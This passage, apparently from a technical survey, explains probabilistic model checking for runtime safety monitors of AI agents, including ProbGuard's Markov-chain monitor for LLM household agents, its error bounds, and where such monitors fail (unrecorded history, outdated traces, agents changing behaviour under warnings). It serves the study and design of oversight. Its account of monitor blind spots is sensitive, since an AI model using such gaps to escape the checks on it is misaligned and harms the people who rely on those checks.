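They tested the shield on the taxiing problem, with a small simulated robot in place of the aircraft. They collected 5,500 images and used 15 percent to adjust the sets and another 15 percent for testing. The robot had 15 possible combinations of position and direction. They tried 95, 99 and 99.5 percent for the sets, and had the shield allow a risk of 10, 20 or 30 percent over the next five steps.

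The conformal shield generally made failures less likely than a shield that relied on a single estimate from the network. At 95 percent confidence, it also completed more runs. At higher confidence levels, the sets became so large that often no action was safe for every state in them, and the robot got stuck. A real aircraft could then stop or alert a human operator.

PRISM calculated these results from a model whose perception probabilities are single estimates from the test images. The roughly 825 images covered 15 states, an average of only about 55 per state, so the calculated failure probabilities have the same weakness as the 500-encounter test of the pedestrian sensor.

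### Learning a Markov chain from an agent's behaviour

In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses actions such as calling a tool or moving an object. Engineers can't write down the agent's transition probabilities in advance, but they can record what it does. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) builds a Markov chain from these recordings, called traces, and uses it to predict danger while the agent is working.

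Experts choose a few yes-or-no questions that matter for safety. For a household agent, these could be whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. The software counts how often the agent moves from one state to another. In one example, the agent went from a state with the stove off to one with the stove on in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17 percent. As BMW's engineers do for their sensors, the software adds one to each count, but only for steps the experts consider possible.

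While the agent is running, PRISM uses the PCTL query P=?[G ¬unsafe] to compute the probability of staying safe from the current state. If the result is below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested this on household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024:

| Monitoring, with a threshold of 0.9 | Unsafe | Task completed |
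|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warning in the prompt | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stopping the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |

ProbGuard was also applied to a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it warned of all seven violations with no false alarms, though the warnings came anywhere from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead. At a threshold of 0.7, it warned up to 38.66 seconds ahead but raised a false alarm in every safe scenario.

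### What the error bound covers

ProbGuard has a "probably approximately correct" error bound. With enough traces, the safety probability from the learned chain is within ε of the true one, with confidence 1 − δ. Wang and colleagues use ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. An error of 0.1 may be acceptable for deciding when to warn a household robot, but it is ten times the limit in the pedestrian example.

For the household agent, the bound requires between 530 and about 100,000 traces. The self-driving system would need impractically many, because it stays in the same state more than 99.9 percent of the time and small errors in the rare transitions have a large effect. A weaker bound, which covers only the monitored property and doesn't add unseen steps to the counts, requires 185 to 1,016 traces. The experiments used 30 traces per task or scenario. They show the monitor can be useful with little data,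 but the bound doesn't apply to them.

The bound covers only sampling error. It assumes that the chosen questions capture everything about the past that affects what the agent does next. If the agent behaves differently after a failed attempt and no question records the failure, the chain can be wrong no matter how many traces there are.

The bound also applies only to the agent and tasks that produced the traces. ProbGuard collects the traces before deployment and doesn't update the chain afterwards. A new language model, a different prompt or an additional tool can change the transition probabilities, so engineers need new traces. New tasks may also need new questions, since a chain built for stove tasks has no state for a flooded bathroom. The warnings can also change the agent's behaviour, and the traces won't reflect this if they came from an agent that never received any warnings. Wang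 and colleagues list updating the chain during operation as future work.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds checks that could reveal some of these problems. Its software, TraceToChain, groups the steps of an agent's traces into states, fits a chain and tests whether the chain describes the traces well enough. One test compares the predicted and actual times to success. Another checks whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves the predictions. On 15 sets of artificial traces where the previous state mattered, the timing test accepted every chain, but the other test correctly rejected them all.

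TraceToChain also calculates an interval for each probability. For one type of agent, the estimated chance of succeeding immediately after a retry was 0.034, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.092. On artificial traces not used for fitting, its predictions of success within a given number of steps were off by at most 0.053. It hasn't yet been tested on raw traces from standard agent benchmarks.

### PCTL requirements for language models

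*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) checks requirements before the system runs. It uses PRISM on an agent that has to visit several places in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. One requirement is P≥0.8[F at_k], which means the agent must reach place k with a probability of at least 0.8. Another requires the agent to avoid the obstacle on each leg with a probability of at least 0.7, which is far below what a road vehicle would need. Each limit must hold for the worst of a given set of strategies.

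*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) takes transition probabilities directly from a language model instead of estimating them from traces. The model generates text one token (a word or part of one) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. These become the transition probabilities of a Markov chain. PRISM can then compute the exact probability that the output for a given input meets a PCTL requirement, for example that certain phases occur in the right order. Engineers need access to the token probabilities, and the overall result still depends on which inputs they include.

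An agent's safety can also depend on things that a monitor can't observe with certainty, such as whether a file contains personal data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that handles this uncertainty without using PCTL. The monitor takes lower and upper probabilities from detectors and computes the highest possible probability of an unsafe state, without assuming that the detectors' errors are independent. Suppose an agent wants to send two files, each of which contains personal data with a probability of at most 0.03. The probability that at least one does is at most 0.06. If the permitted limit is 0.05, the monitor blocks the action, even though each file on its own would pass.
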